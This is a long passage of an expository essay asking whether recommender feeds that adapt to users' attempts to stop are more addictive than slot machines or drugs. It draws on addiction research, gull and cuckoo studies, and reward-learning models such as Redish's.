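# Addictive rewards that adapt to the user's resistance: recommender systems compared with drugs and gambling machines

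## What it means for a reward to adapt to resistance

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems pick the next video on TikTok and YouTube Shorts and order the posts on Instagram and Facebook. Critics often compare these services with addictive drugs or slot machines, because all of them deliver rewards that people keep coming back for, sometimes for longer than they meant to. But a recommender system also records what the user does and changes what it offers next, while a drug or slot machine works by the same rule whether or not the user is trying to stop.

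A slot machine's odds don't change when a player tries to stop. Suppose a woman is playing a machine that pays out on one spin in ten, on average, and decides that her next spin will be her last. Her chance of winning on that spin is one in ten. If she loses, puts on her coat, then hesitates and sits down to play again, her chance is still one in ten. Gambling rules commonly require the odds to stay fixed during play.

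A woman opens a video feed, meaning to watch for ten minutes before bed. Twenty minutes later, she is trying to wind down. She skips two baking videos after a second each, though she watched six to the end earlier, and then watches half of a dog rescue clip. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* (Ge, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lists the signals that update such a feed, including viewing time, completed and repeated views, skips, pauses and likes. Her skips therefore affect which video comes next, and she would probably have got a different one if she had kept watching. If she closes the app, the system can use when she left and what was on the screen just before to choose videos the next time she opens it.

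Resistance here means anything a user does that reduces use, such as skipping, putting on a coat to leave, closing the app, setting a time limit or quitting for good.

### Fixed and adaptive sources

Psychologists call an event a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. A gambling win, a drug dose or an enjoyable video can be a reinforcer. A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses produce a reinforcer, and when. For example, a schedule can reward every tenth press or give each spin a one-in-ten chance of winning.

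The slot machine's schedule is random but fixed, because the probability of winning each spin is 0.1 whatever the player has done so far. Thirty losing spins in a row have a probability of 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent, so a regular player will meet such runs fairly often. After one, her probability of winning the next spin is still 0.1, though she may feel that the machine has turned against her or that a win is due.

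A source of reward is adaptive if it changes its rule for rewarding a user based on that user's behaviour, and fixed if it does not, even if its rewards are random. Two people with different histories get the same odds from the same slot machine but different videos from the same video app. The app's learning algorithm is itself a rule that programmers set before either person arrived, but the app is adaptive because the algorithm changes how it chooses videos for each person. Drugs are fixed sources by this definition because, although repeated doses change the user's body, the next dose does not depend on whether she tried to quit last week.

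Two ordinary processes weaken a rewarded behaviour. Extinction is the decline of a learned behaviour when it no longer brings a reward. If a slot machine stopped paying out, a player would eventually stop using it, but this might take a while because thirty losing spins in a row can look like bad luck. Satiation is the temporary fall in a reward's value after repeated exposure. The seventh baking video gives less pleasure than the first, but the pleasure returns after a break. An adaptive source could interfere with both processes by replacing a reward that starts to lose its effect before the user loses interest in the source itself.

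The slot-machine comparison is also less well supported than its popularity suggests. Good videos turn up unpredictably among dull ones, and Ge and colleagues think this may keep people swiping even when they are only moderately satisfied. But they call the mechanism "incompletely tested" in short-video feeds, because unpredictability, novelty, video quality and the algorithm's adaptation usually vary together, which makes it hard to tell which of them keeps people swiping.

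### Tastes, satiation and attempts to stop

A feed can adapt to a user's tastes by showing her more baking videos when she finishes the ones she gets. It can also adapt to satiation, switching to travel videos when she starts skipping baking and bringing baking back the next week. And it can adapt to her attempts to stop, by showing her whatever tends to keep people who are about to leave. Most users would welcome the first two kinds of adaptation. The third has no counterpart in a drug or a slot machine's odds, and it is the reason to ask whether adaptive rewards are more dangerous.

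From inside the system these are hard to tell apart. What it can observe is disengagement, a drop in use, and the same two skips could mean that she never much liked baking, that she has had enough of it for tonight, or that she wants to go to sleep. A system that only maximises use has no need to settle which. For each candidate video it estimates the chance that she keeps watching, and that estimate is an average over the possible causes:

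chance of continued watching = sum over causes of (probability of the cause, given her behaviour) × (chance that she keeps watching that video, given the cause)

Suppose that half of the users who quickly skip two recommendations late at night are tired of baking content, and the other half are trying to go to bed.

| Next video | Keeps watching if tired of baking | Keeps watching if trying to go to bed | Average |
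|---|---|---|---|
| Another baking video | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| A travel video | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Part one of a cliffhanger story | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The system picks the cliffhanger because it keeps so many of the people who were trying to leave. Travel would have been the better choice for a user who was merely tired of baking. Nothing in the calculation represents bedtime or an intent to defeat anyone. The system doesn't need to compute the two middle columns, because it can learn the averages directly from what earlier users did. Bandit algorithms, for example, do this by trying options and recording the results.

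How far real feeds behave like this depends on what their operators train them to do. *Compass* (2026), which presents a tool for bringing feeds closer to what users want on reflection, describes social media algorithms as built to maximise engagement by learning from clicks, watch time and likes. Many also weigh other aims, and Ge and colleagues point out that some deliberately add variety. It also depends on whether there are many videos like the cliffhanger. If the same videos hold bored users and departing users equally well, a feed that adapts to resistance is only matching users' tastes well.

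But a feed can easily change in ways that nobody planned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains how a temporary change to a feed can have effects after it ends. Users respond to the change, and the recommender learns from their responses, which alters what it shows later. The paper also identifies a limit on adaptation. When a system rarely shows someone a category, it gets little evidence about that person's interest in it, so its estimate of that interest can stay wrong for a long time.

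### Addiction, habit or neither

Dependence here means use that has become hard to control and continues despite harm. Long hours alone do not establish it. Psychiatrists define substance addiction in much the same way. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction* describes a loss of control that leads to persistent use despite its consequences, in which the substance takes priority over other rewards and activities. Ge and colleagues apply this idea to short videos, looking for difficulty disengaging and interference with everyday life. They do not treat frequent use alone as a problem.

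Two diagnostic manuals contain the official definitions of behavioural addictions. The American Psychiatric Association classed pathological gambling as an impulse-control disorder until 2013, when the fifth edition of its manual, the DSM-5, grouped gambling disorder with the substance addictions. It listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. The World Health Organization's current International Classification of Diseases, the ICD-11, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder as diagnoses. Neither manual lists problematic social media use as a disorder, but Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that it might fit a residual ICD-11 category, "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviours".

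A reward does not have to adapt to cause dependence. Both manuals include gambling, and people became dependent on machines with fixed odds long before anyone built a personalised feed, so adaptation could only add to an existing danger.

Whether heavy feed use belongs in the same class is disputed. One view is that most of it is habit. *Media mastery and digital devices* describes habit as automatic, repeated behaviour set off by external cues, and it need not involve dependency. Esther Rincón, a psychologist at San Pablo CEU University, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025) that someone who scrolls in bed every night has a habit, but that the habit has become a need if a night without scrolling leaves them restless and irritable.

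The best-known recent evidence for the habit view comes from Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, whose work is summarised in Nature Asia's *Psychology: Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). They surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction. They suspected that news coverage contributed to this overestimate. In three years of American news, they found 4,383 articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

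The gap between 18 and 2 per cent is large, but 2 per cent of 380 is only about eight people, and the average participant was 44 years old. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, wanted it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. The experiment measured how people felt about their control over Instagram, not whether they could stop using it.

Other surveys give very different results. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) classed 436 of 1,590 TikTok users, or 27 per cent, as "highly likely addicted". Of these, 78 qualified only because they agreed that they were addicted. The other 358 scored at least 3 out of 5, the middle of the scale, on four or more of six questions about symptoms, which is not a strict threshold. TikTok may well be harder to leave than Instagram,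 and its users are younger, but much of the difference could come from how the surveys measured addiction. Estimates of problematic social media use across the world range from 3.5 to 25 per cent, and *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* attributes this range to the lack of shared criteria and tools.

The usual scales for problematic social media use may be misleading. They borrow six signs from addiction research: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person wants more and more of it), mood modification, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, gave two such scales to 2,761 Spanish adolescents. Mood modification, withdrawal, conflict and relapse were associated with more depression, anxiety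 and loneliness, but salience and tolerance were associated with less of all three and with higher life satisfaction. A total score therefore mixes strong interest with problematic use. An adaptive feed that simply got better at finding videos people love could raise their salience and tolerance scores, and so the total, without making anyone dependent.

Hours of use are no better as a substitute. Yang and colleagues trained software on the TikTok records of 107 participants to identify those highly likely to be addicted. It did so only moderately well, although that group watched more and returned more often. In *Beyond time spent online* (2026), Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues asked 291 users about their weekly hours, their motives and how they judged their own use. Hours predicted addiction scores at first, but not reliably once the analysis included the other answers. The strongest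 predictor was using social media to escape or to manage emotions, followed by a tendency to reconsider one's own use after hearing warnings about it. The link with warnings fits Anderson and Wood's suspicion, but it could equally mean that people in real difficulty pay more attention to warnings.

Many clinicians and, since November 2026, an international commission of *The Lancet Psychiatry* take the other side of the dispute. The commission wants governments to treat problematic internet use as a public health problem and to regulate features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and it considers the evidence sufficient to act on now. Rincón, who insists that habit is not addiction, also reports very serious cases in practice, including children who fail at school. José César Perales, an experimental psychologist at the University of Granada, replied to the commission in SMC España's *Una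 comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet...* (2026). He objects that its members think too much alike and selected the evidence that suited them. He also rejects the category of "problematic internet use", which he thinks makes about as much sense as problematic use of the city, because the internet is an environment in which people do countless different things.

Perales has a point about the category, but the objection does not rule out a narrower one. Watching a personalised feed is a specific activity, and some people say they cannot stop. Infinite scroll and autoplay can work in the same way for every user. They may well be harmful, but proof of that would not show that adaptation is harmful.

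### The claims to be tested

The worry about adaptive rewards contains three separate claims, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for all of them.

The most modest claim is that adaptation increases use. To test it, researchers need to compare how long and how often people use a feed that responds to their behaviour with how long and how often similar people use one that does not.

A stronger claim is that adaptation increases dependence. An increase in the time people spend is not enough to show this, because people also spend more time on things that have become better. The evidence has to show that users have less control over their use and suffer more harm, preferably with measures that distinguish these from enthusiasm.

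The remaining claim is that adaptation makes quitting harder, and only people who try to cut down or leave can provide evidence for it. It could be true even if adaptation had little effect on the average user, since a feed might barely affect contented viewers and still draw back those trying to leave. It is also the easiest claim to test badly, because switching off all personalisation removes both the match to a user's tastes and any response to her attempts to leave. If people then found it easier to quit, the reason might only be that the videos had become duller.

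## Exaggerated stimuli in animals, and deceivers that evolve

The idea that an artificial stimulus can provoke a stronger response than a natural one comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and above all from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's mid-twentieth-century work with gulls. Tinbergen's models, such as a painted stick, stayed the same whatever the bird did. Cuckoos, which leave their young for other birds to raise, are closer to a source that adapts, because they have evolved as their hosts came to resist them.

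### Model bills and dummy eggs

Herring gull chicks peck at a red patch on their parent's yellow bill, which prompts the parent to bring up food. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours and counted the pecks. In the data he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though later writers often cite the result as a preference for red. He blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. In an essay excerpted by Machteld (2013), the biologist Carel ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's accounts of the study drifted from the original data.

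ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran the experiment both ways with replicas of the models. When they showed red more often than the other colours, it was not the favourite. When they showed every model equally often, red came first. Tinbergen had been right about the chicks, on the strength of an experiment he never did.

The extra showings had made the chicks peck less at the red model, although the model had not changed. This could be habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, or extinction, since the model bill provided no food. An adaptive source could have switched to the black patch when the pecking slowed.

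In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that gull chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip than at a lifelike head. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus, meaning one that produces a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator. In 30 seconds they pecked at it 21.7 times on average, only about a quarter more than the 17.1 pecks they gave a flat card model of an adult's head.

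It is still uncertain why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. But Ross-Smith's model of a head seen from below drew only 16.2 pecks, no more than the ordinary side view. The rod may instead look like a worm. In an earlier study by other researchers, chicks called to model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If they took the rod for food, it was not an exaggerated version of the parent. Exaggeration also helped only up to a point. When Ross-Smith offered 54 chicks rods between 1 and 12 millimetres thick, pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 millimetres.

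Tinbergen and his students also made dummy eggs, and many birds preferred eggs that were bigger or more strongly marked than their own. His pupil Gerard Baerends took about two hundred fakes, including square eggs and giant ones, to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared about size and shape and hardly at all about colour or spots. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, also cites Baerends's work for a preference for slightly larger eggs, but says the most attractive egg was more finely speckled than a real one as well.

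### How learning can produce the same effect

Ross-Smith's chicks had no experience of a parent's bill, so they cannot have learned to prefer the rod. But animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli, through what psychologists call peak shift. A researcher rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to another that differs along some scale, such as size or the colour of a light. The animal then responds most strongly to a new stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

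A common explanation is that both lessons spread to similar stimuli. Suppose a bird gets food for pecking at a 10-millimetre disc and nothing for pecking at an 8-millimetre disc. With some invented numbers for the strength of each lesson, its tendency to peck is the difference between them:

| Disc | Learned from reward | Learned from non-reward | Tendency to peck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 50 | 60 | −10 |
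| 9 mm | 85 | 50 | 35 |
| 10 mm | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 11 mm | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| 12 mm | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The 11-millimetre disc draws the strongest response, although pecking at it has never brought food, because it is close in size to the rewarded disc and far from the unrewarded one.

Some researchers regard peak shift and supernormal stimuli as essentially the same, while Ross-Smith suggests treating them as two ends of a continuum, with more or less learning involved. The learned version is more plausible for videos. Someone who has enjoyed lively baking videos and been bored by slow ones might well prefer a video livelier than any she has seen. A recommender system could detect this preference by testing such a video, but so could a human editor, who might then make every video that way for everybody. Peak shift can explain why someone would prefer an exaggerated video to a familiar one, but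 not why anyone would keep watching after the novelty had gone.

### Cuckoos and their hosts

A female common cuckoo visits a small bird's nest in the afternoon, removes one egg and lays her own in its place, all in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and pushes the other eggs out. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves. Biologists call this deception, though the cuckoo need not intend to deceive.

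*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) used cuckoos as an example of an evolutionary arms race, in which each side's adaptations change which traits succeed on the other. Dawkins and Krebs had earlier argued that many animal signals are best understood as manipulation. On this view, a signal evolves because it gets the receiver to do something that benefits the sender, whether or not it is accurate.

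Davies and Michael Brooke tested for an arms race by putting model eggs in the nests of reed warblers, a common host in Britain. The warblers rejected eggs unlike their own at 69 per cent of nests, but accepted 97 per cent of matching eggs. They were more likely to reject a matching egg if it appeared at dawn or before they had begun to lay. Cuckoos lay their matching eggs in the afternoon, after the hosts have begun. Among other hosts, the better a species is at spotting odd eggs, the more closely its cuckoos' eggs match its own. Dunnocks do not reject odd eggs, and cuckoos lay speckled brown eggs among the dunnocks' plain blue ones. Birds that cuckoos cannot use as hosts, such as those that nest in holes, also seldom reject odd eggs, which suggests that rejection evolved as a defence against cuckoos.

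A warbler trying to reject a cuckoo's egg can throw out one of her own instead. Davies estimates that she makes this mistake 30 per cent of the time when the eggs match, and that she breaks an average of half an egg of her own when she does find the cuckoo's egg. If she attempts rejection in a parasitised nest with three warbler eggs left, an expected 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 of them survive. She can also lose eggs by mistake when no cuckoo has laid in her nest.

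| Eggs the warbler keeps, on average | Cuckoo egg in nest | No cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every egg | 0 | 4 |
| Rejects suspicious eggs | 1.75 | 3.6 |

If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, the two strategies do equally well when 4(1 − p) = 1.75p + 3.6(1 − p), which gives p of about 19 per cent. Below that, a warbler does better to accept every egg, even though it occasionally raises a cuckoo.

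The warblers' behaviour roughly fits this. When Davies and Brooke put a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, which made the danger look greater, rejection of matching eggs rose to 56 per cent. At Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, cuckoos laid in 22 per cent of nests in 1985 but in only 2 to 6 per cent by 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected odd-looking eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change. The birds were probably adjusting their behaviour to the risk, so even in this classic evolutionary arms race, individuals can change some of their defences within a lifetime.

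### Chicks that call for more

Some hosts of the common cuckoo are good at spotting strange eggs, yet they still feed a cuckoo chick that grows to six times their own weight. The biologist Arnon Lotem has proposed that learning to recognise chicks would be too risky. If a pair's first brood were a lone cuckoo, they would learn to recognise cuckoos as their young and would reject their own chicks from then on.

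However, accepting the chick does not guarantee it enough food. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo, and the warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. The chicks' calls explained the difference. One warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times. When the researchers played cuckoo calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. Recordings of a warbler brood worked just as well. *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) later explained how the cuckoo exploits the begging signals that warblers use with their own young.

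The cuckoo chick's call gets it only about as much food as an average brood receives, though people often describe the call as supernormal. The warblers can work harder for a short time, but Davies suggests that pushing them further might not help the chick, because it depends on them for weeks and they could not keep up the effort.

A cuckoo chick's begging call that has evolved to suit one host species can reduce feeding by another. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where barn swallows rarely raise cuckoos. They used 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023. The researchers expected cuckoo calls to make the parents bring more food, but males brought less than they did when the speaker was silent or played swallow chicks.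 Females also brought less when they heard cuckoo chicks from reed warbler nests. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones, but that cannot explain why males brought less food than they did in silence.

Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, an Australian species, gets round this problem within a single nest. It usually lays in the nests of superb fairy-wrens, and its newly hatched chicks call like young fairy-wrens. In *Socially Acquired Host-Specific Mimicry and the Evolution of Host Races*, Langmore, Maurer and colleagues (2008) moved cuckoo eggs into the nests of another host, the buff-rumped thornbill. The chicks began with the fairy-wren call, then their calls became more variable, and soon they sounded like young thornbills. They had no thornbill chicks to copy, because they had pushed them out. In *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds*, ten Cate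 (2021) suggests that the parents probably brought more food after calls that sounded right, reinforcing those calls. Great spotted cuckoos did not come to match a new host in this way, so not all cuckoos have this ability.

A University of Cambridge research group reports that fairy-wrens resist by abandoning the cuckoo chick at 40 per cent of nests, more often when its call sounds wrong. The group also reports that females get better at recognising cuckoo chicks after raising young of their own. A chick that learns the right call is therefore less likely to starve. But it can learn the call by repeating whichever calls bring food, without detecting that a female is about to leave.

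### How far the comparison with feeds goes

The bronze-cuckoo chick is the closest natural parallel to a recommender system. It varies its behavior and keeps whatever works on the host parents raising it. This shows that feedback alone can fit a stimulus to an individual receiver, but it isn't evidence that a recommender system can do the same to a person who wants to stop using it.

Egg mimicry is a much looser parallel. A cuckoo cannot change the colour of its eggs after a warbler throws one out. Eggs that look more like the host's become common only over many generations, and they match the host population as a whole, whereas a feed can respond to one person's skips within minutes.

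Hosts have also had time to evolve defences. Video feeds have existed for far less than one human lifetime, so their users can only learn defences or get them from friends, software and laws. The Wicken Fen warblers suggest that flexible defences can matter a good deal. But a warbler can compare a strange egg with her own, while a user has no obvious way to see what her feed would look like if nothing in it had adapted to keep her there. If she turns off recommendations to avoid a few cliffhangers, she may also miss videos she would have been glad to see. Like a warbler where cuckoos are scarce, she may reasonably decide not to bother.

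The theory of which side wins an evolutionary arms race applies poorly to recommender systems. Dawkins and Krebs proposed the "life-dinner principle", by which the side under stronger selection tends to evolve faster. A rabbit that loses the chase dies, while a fox that loses it only misses dinner. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, contrast this with the rare-enemy principle, by which prey evolve little defence against a threat they seldom meet. Applied literally, both principles would favour the user, because she loses a night's sleep where the company loses a few minutes of viewing, and because she meets the feed every day. But high stakes speed up evolution only when they affect who leaves descendants, and users are not evolving resistance to video feeds.

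Another difference is that many people get something they want from a feed, whereas a reed warbler gains nothing from raising a cuckoo. Dawkins and Krebs also considered flowers and bees, whose evolution in response to each other may settle at a point that suits both. A feed that learns someone's taste in baking videos could be more like a flower than a cuckoo.

The term "supernormal stimulus" has spread beyond ethology. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett has argued that television exaggerates social cues such as laughter and smiling faces, much as junk food caters to cravings for salt, sugar and fat. This is a reasonable hypothesis about particular features, and researchers could test it by varying them, but it explains little about feeds in general. An ethologist can compare pecks at a rod with pecks at a model bill, but a feed contains jokes, news, recipes and arguments, and it is unclear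 what natural stimulus they all exaggerate. Without one, calling a feed supernormal only restates that people watch it a lot. Even the gull chick experiments were cited for half a century without anyone establishing which features of the rod mattered or why. Those experiments also counted pecks over half a minute, which measures how attractive a stimulus is but not whether an animal would have trouble giving it up.

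## How dependence develops on a drug that does not respond

For decades, addiction researchers have mostly used drugs to study what makes a reward hard to give up. If a new smoker and someone trying to quit after twenty years react differently to the same dose of nicotine, the difference must come from their bodies, memories or surroundings.

### Tolerance and withdrawal

Tolerance means that a drug's effect weakens with repeated use, so a person needs more of it to feel the same. Withdrawal means the unpleasant symptoms that follow when she stops. The same bodily adjustment can cause both. Redish (2021) explains in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that addictive drugs imitate or boost the brain's own signalling chemicals, and that nerve cells flooded with such a chemical become less sensitive to it. The usual dose then has less effect, and without a dose the person is worse off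 than before she first took the drug.

In 1974, the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a general account of pleasure called opponent-process theory. A drug sets off a pleasant a-process, and the brain counters it with an unpleasant b-process that starts slowly, fades slowly and grows with repeated use. Suppose a new user has an a-process of 10 and a b-process of 2. She gets a high of 8, then a low of 2 once the drug wears off. If the b-process grows to 9, the same dose gives her a high of 1 and a low of 9. She now takes the drug mainly to relieve the low, and each dose strengthens the b-process that causes it.

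Some evidence from rats fits this. Rats will work for a weak electric current to certain parts of the brain, and the weakest current they will work for indicates how responsive their reward system is. In *Low dose cocaine self-administration transiently increases but high dose cocaine persistently decreases*, Kenny, Polis and colleagues (2003) found that 10 or 20 injections of cocaine briefly made rats' reward systems more responsive, while a high intake made them persistently less responsive.

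Rats also adjust their intake to the dose. Redish describes models in which a rat presses a lever for cocaine whenever the level in its body falls below a set point, which explains why it presses more often when each dose is smaller. In these experiments, the rat adapts to a fixed rule for supplying the drug.

Withdrawal cannot fully explain addiction. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, point out that cocaine is highly addictive even though stopping it often causes only modest symptoms. One study followed cocaine users through 28 days of abstinence and found no lasting disturbance of mood or biology. People also relapse months or years after detoxification, when withdrawal is long over.

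### Wanting more and liking no more

Robinson and Berridge proposed another explanation, incentive sensitisation, in 1993. It began with their conclusion that dopamine, a brain chemical, is necessary for wanting a reward but not for liking it. Most researchers at the time thought dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

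According to their theory, repeated drug use makes a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a lighter or a familiar bar. This is called sensitisation. It is the opposite of tolerance, but both can happen in the same person. She may enjoy the drug as much as before, or less, while the lighter sets off a stronger urge to take it. Sensitisation can last for months or years after she stops.

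In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more, even though they felt nothing from either and told the researchers that both were worthless.

Addiction depends on the pattern of use as well as the amount. Rats that take cocaine in short binges with pauses between them become more sensitised, and behave more like addicts, than rats with continuous access for many hours a day. Most users never become addicted, however. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin do.

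The evidence in humans is less consistent. Some brain scans of addicted people show a weaker dopamine response, although the theory predicts a stronger one. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitisation appears mainly in places a person associates with the drug, and a scanner is not one of them. This may well be right, since smokers who work as flight attendants reportedly feel little craving until a long flight is nearly over. But it also means a weak response in a laboratory is little evidence against the theory.

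### From choice to habit

According to a third family of theories, drug use starts as a choice and becomes a habit. To tell choice from habit, researchers train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with a substance that causes nausea. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit rather than because it wants the food. Rats usually stop pressing if they have had only a little training but continue if they have had a lot, and several drugs seem to speed up the shift to habit.

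Human cocaine users show a similar pattern. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, from Science in the Classroom, describes an experiment in which people learned to respond to pictures for rewards, some of which then lost their value. Cocaine users kept responding to the pictures linked to worthless rewards more often than other participants did, though both groups responded equally often for rewards that still had value.

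Habit could explain why a smoker lights a cigarette without thinking, but it does not explain well what a user does when she has no money and her dealer has moved. Robinson and Berridge argue that she then has to solve new problems every day, which is close to the opposite of a habit. They also object that an animal may keep seeking a drug for other reasons, including a very strong urge.

### An error that learning cannot remove

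Many psychologists and neuroscientists describe learning from rewards with a simple rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value a person expects from an action, such as lighting a cigarette, and r is the reward she actually gets. The difference, r − V, is the prediction error. It is positive if the reward is better than she expected and negative if it is worse. The learning rate, α (alpha), is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the error she corrects each time. The arrow means the result becomes the new V.

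Suppose r is 10, α is 0.2 and V starts at 0. The first error is 10, so V rises to 2. The next error is 8, so V rises to 3.6. After a few dozen rewards V is almost 10, the error is close to zero and learning stops, although the reward is unchanged. If the reward then disappears, r becomes 0 and V falls by a fifth each time she tries again, which is the simplest account of extinction.

Dopamine appears to carry the prediction error. When researchers recorded from dopamine neurons in macaques, most fired more after an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully expected one and fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* puts the share of such neurons at 55 to 80 per cent.

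In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug produced dopamine directly. The brain would register a better-than-expected reward however well the person had learned to expect it. His full model also covers delays and chains of actions, but for a single action with an immediate reward it reduces to this:

error = whichever is larger, (r − V + D) or D

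D is the extra dopamine signal that comes from the drug's chemistry. With r at 10, α at 0.2 and D at 1, the expected value develops like this:

| Number of rewards | V for an ordinary reward | V for a drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 27.9 |

V keeps growing because Redish assumes that the error never falls below D, however high V is. Each dose therefore raises V a little more, and the model gradually moves from ordinary use to addiction although the drug stays the same. If Redish had only added D to the reward, V would have levelled off at 11, and the drug would have been a slightly better reward than the other one.

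Redish expected the body to limit the drug's effect, so that real values would not grow for ever. He showed that the model behaves much the same if all rewards become 1 per cent less effective with every dose, which keeps the values finite. The simulated user still chooses an alternative reward over the drug if it is large enough, though the more often she has taken the drug, the larger the alternative has to be.

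### Testing the model

Redish's model predicts that an effect called blocking does not occur with drugs. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and a tone is then added to the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the light already predicts the food, leaving no error to learn from. In the model, a drug always produces an error, so the rat should learn about the tone too. A human user would keep picking up new triggers, such as a song or a street corner, long after the old ones predicted the drug perfectly.

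The first test contradicted Redish's model. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues reported in 2007 that rats showed normal blocking with cocaine. Another group let rats press two levers for equal doses, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should still gain value, because even a small dose adds value, but the results did not fit this prediction.

In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested nicotine. They thought it a fairer test than cocaine because nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire more, while cocaine mainly stops the brain from clearing dopamine away. They gave 134 male rats either food or nicotine and later let them press a lever that switched on the second signal. A score of 0.5 meant a rat had no preference between that lever and one that did nothing.

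| Reward | Nothing to block the second signal | First signal already predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Food produced blocking, but nicotine did not. However, the nicotine rats barely learned about the second signal even when nothing interfered, so there was hardly any learning to block. The difference between the food and nicotine results was also not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08). The seven rats that had responded most to nicotine did better, with a score of 0.74, but seven animals selected for their high scores are weak evidence. Redish later wrote that such rats showed blocking with food and not with nicotine, exactly as he had predicted, but each rat received only one of the two.

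Measurements of dopamine support Redish better. Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, recorded dopamine in mice that learned to work for a fatty liquid, for cocaine or for direct stimulation of their dopamine cells. As the mice learned, a dopamine signal appeared at the cue for every kind of reward. The signal at delivery vanished for the fatty liquid but persisted for cocaine and stimulation. Redish predicted this persistent signal, although it does not show that the drug's value keeps growing. The mice's preferences also varied widely, and some chose only the fatty liquid.

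*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) presents a later version of the model, in which the user's threshold for reward rises with long exposure. This version can account for blocking with cocaine. The rising threshold brings the model closer to describing tolerance, and it explains even more of the dependence by changes in the user.

### Working for a drug and losing it

Most of this animal evidence comes from self-administration experiments, in which a rat with a thin tube in a vein presses a lever or pokes its nose into a hole to receive a dose. At first, one response usually delivers one dose. Researchers can then require more responses per dose to see how many the rat will make.

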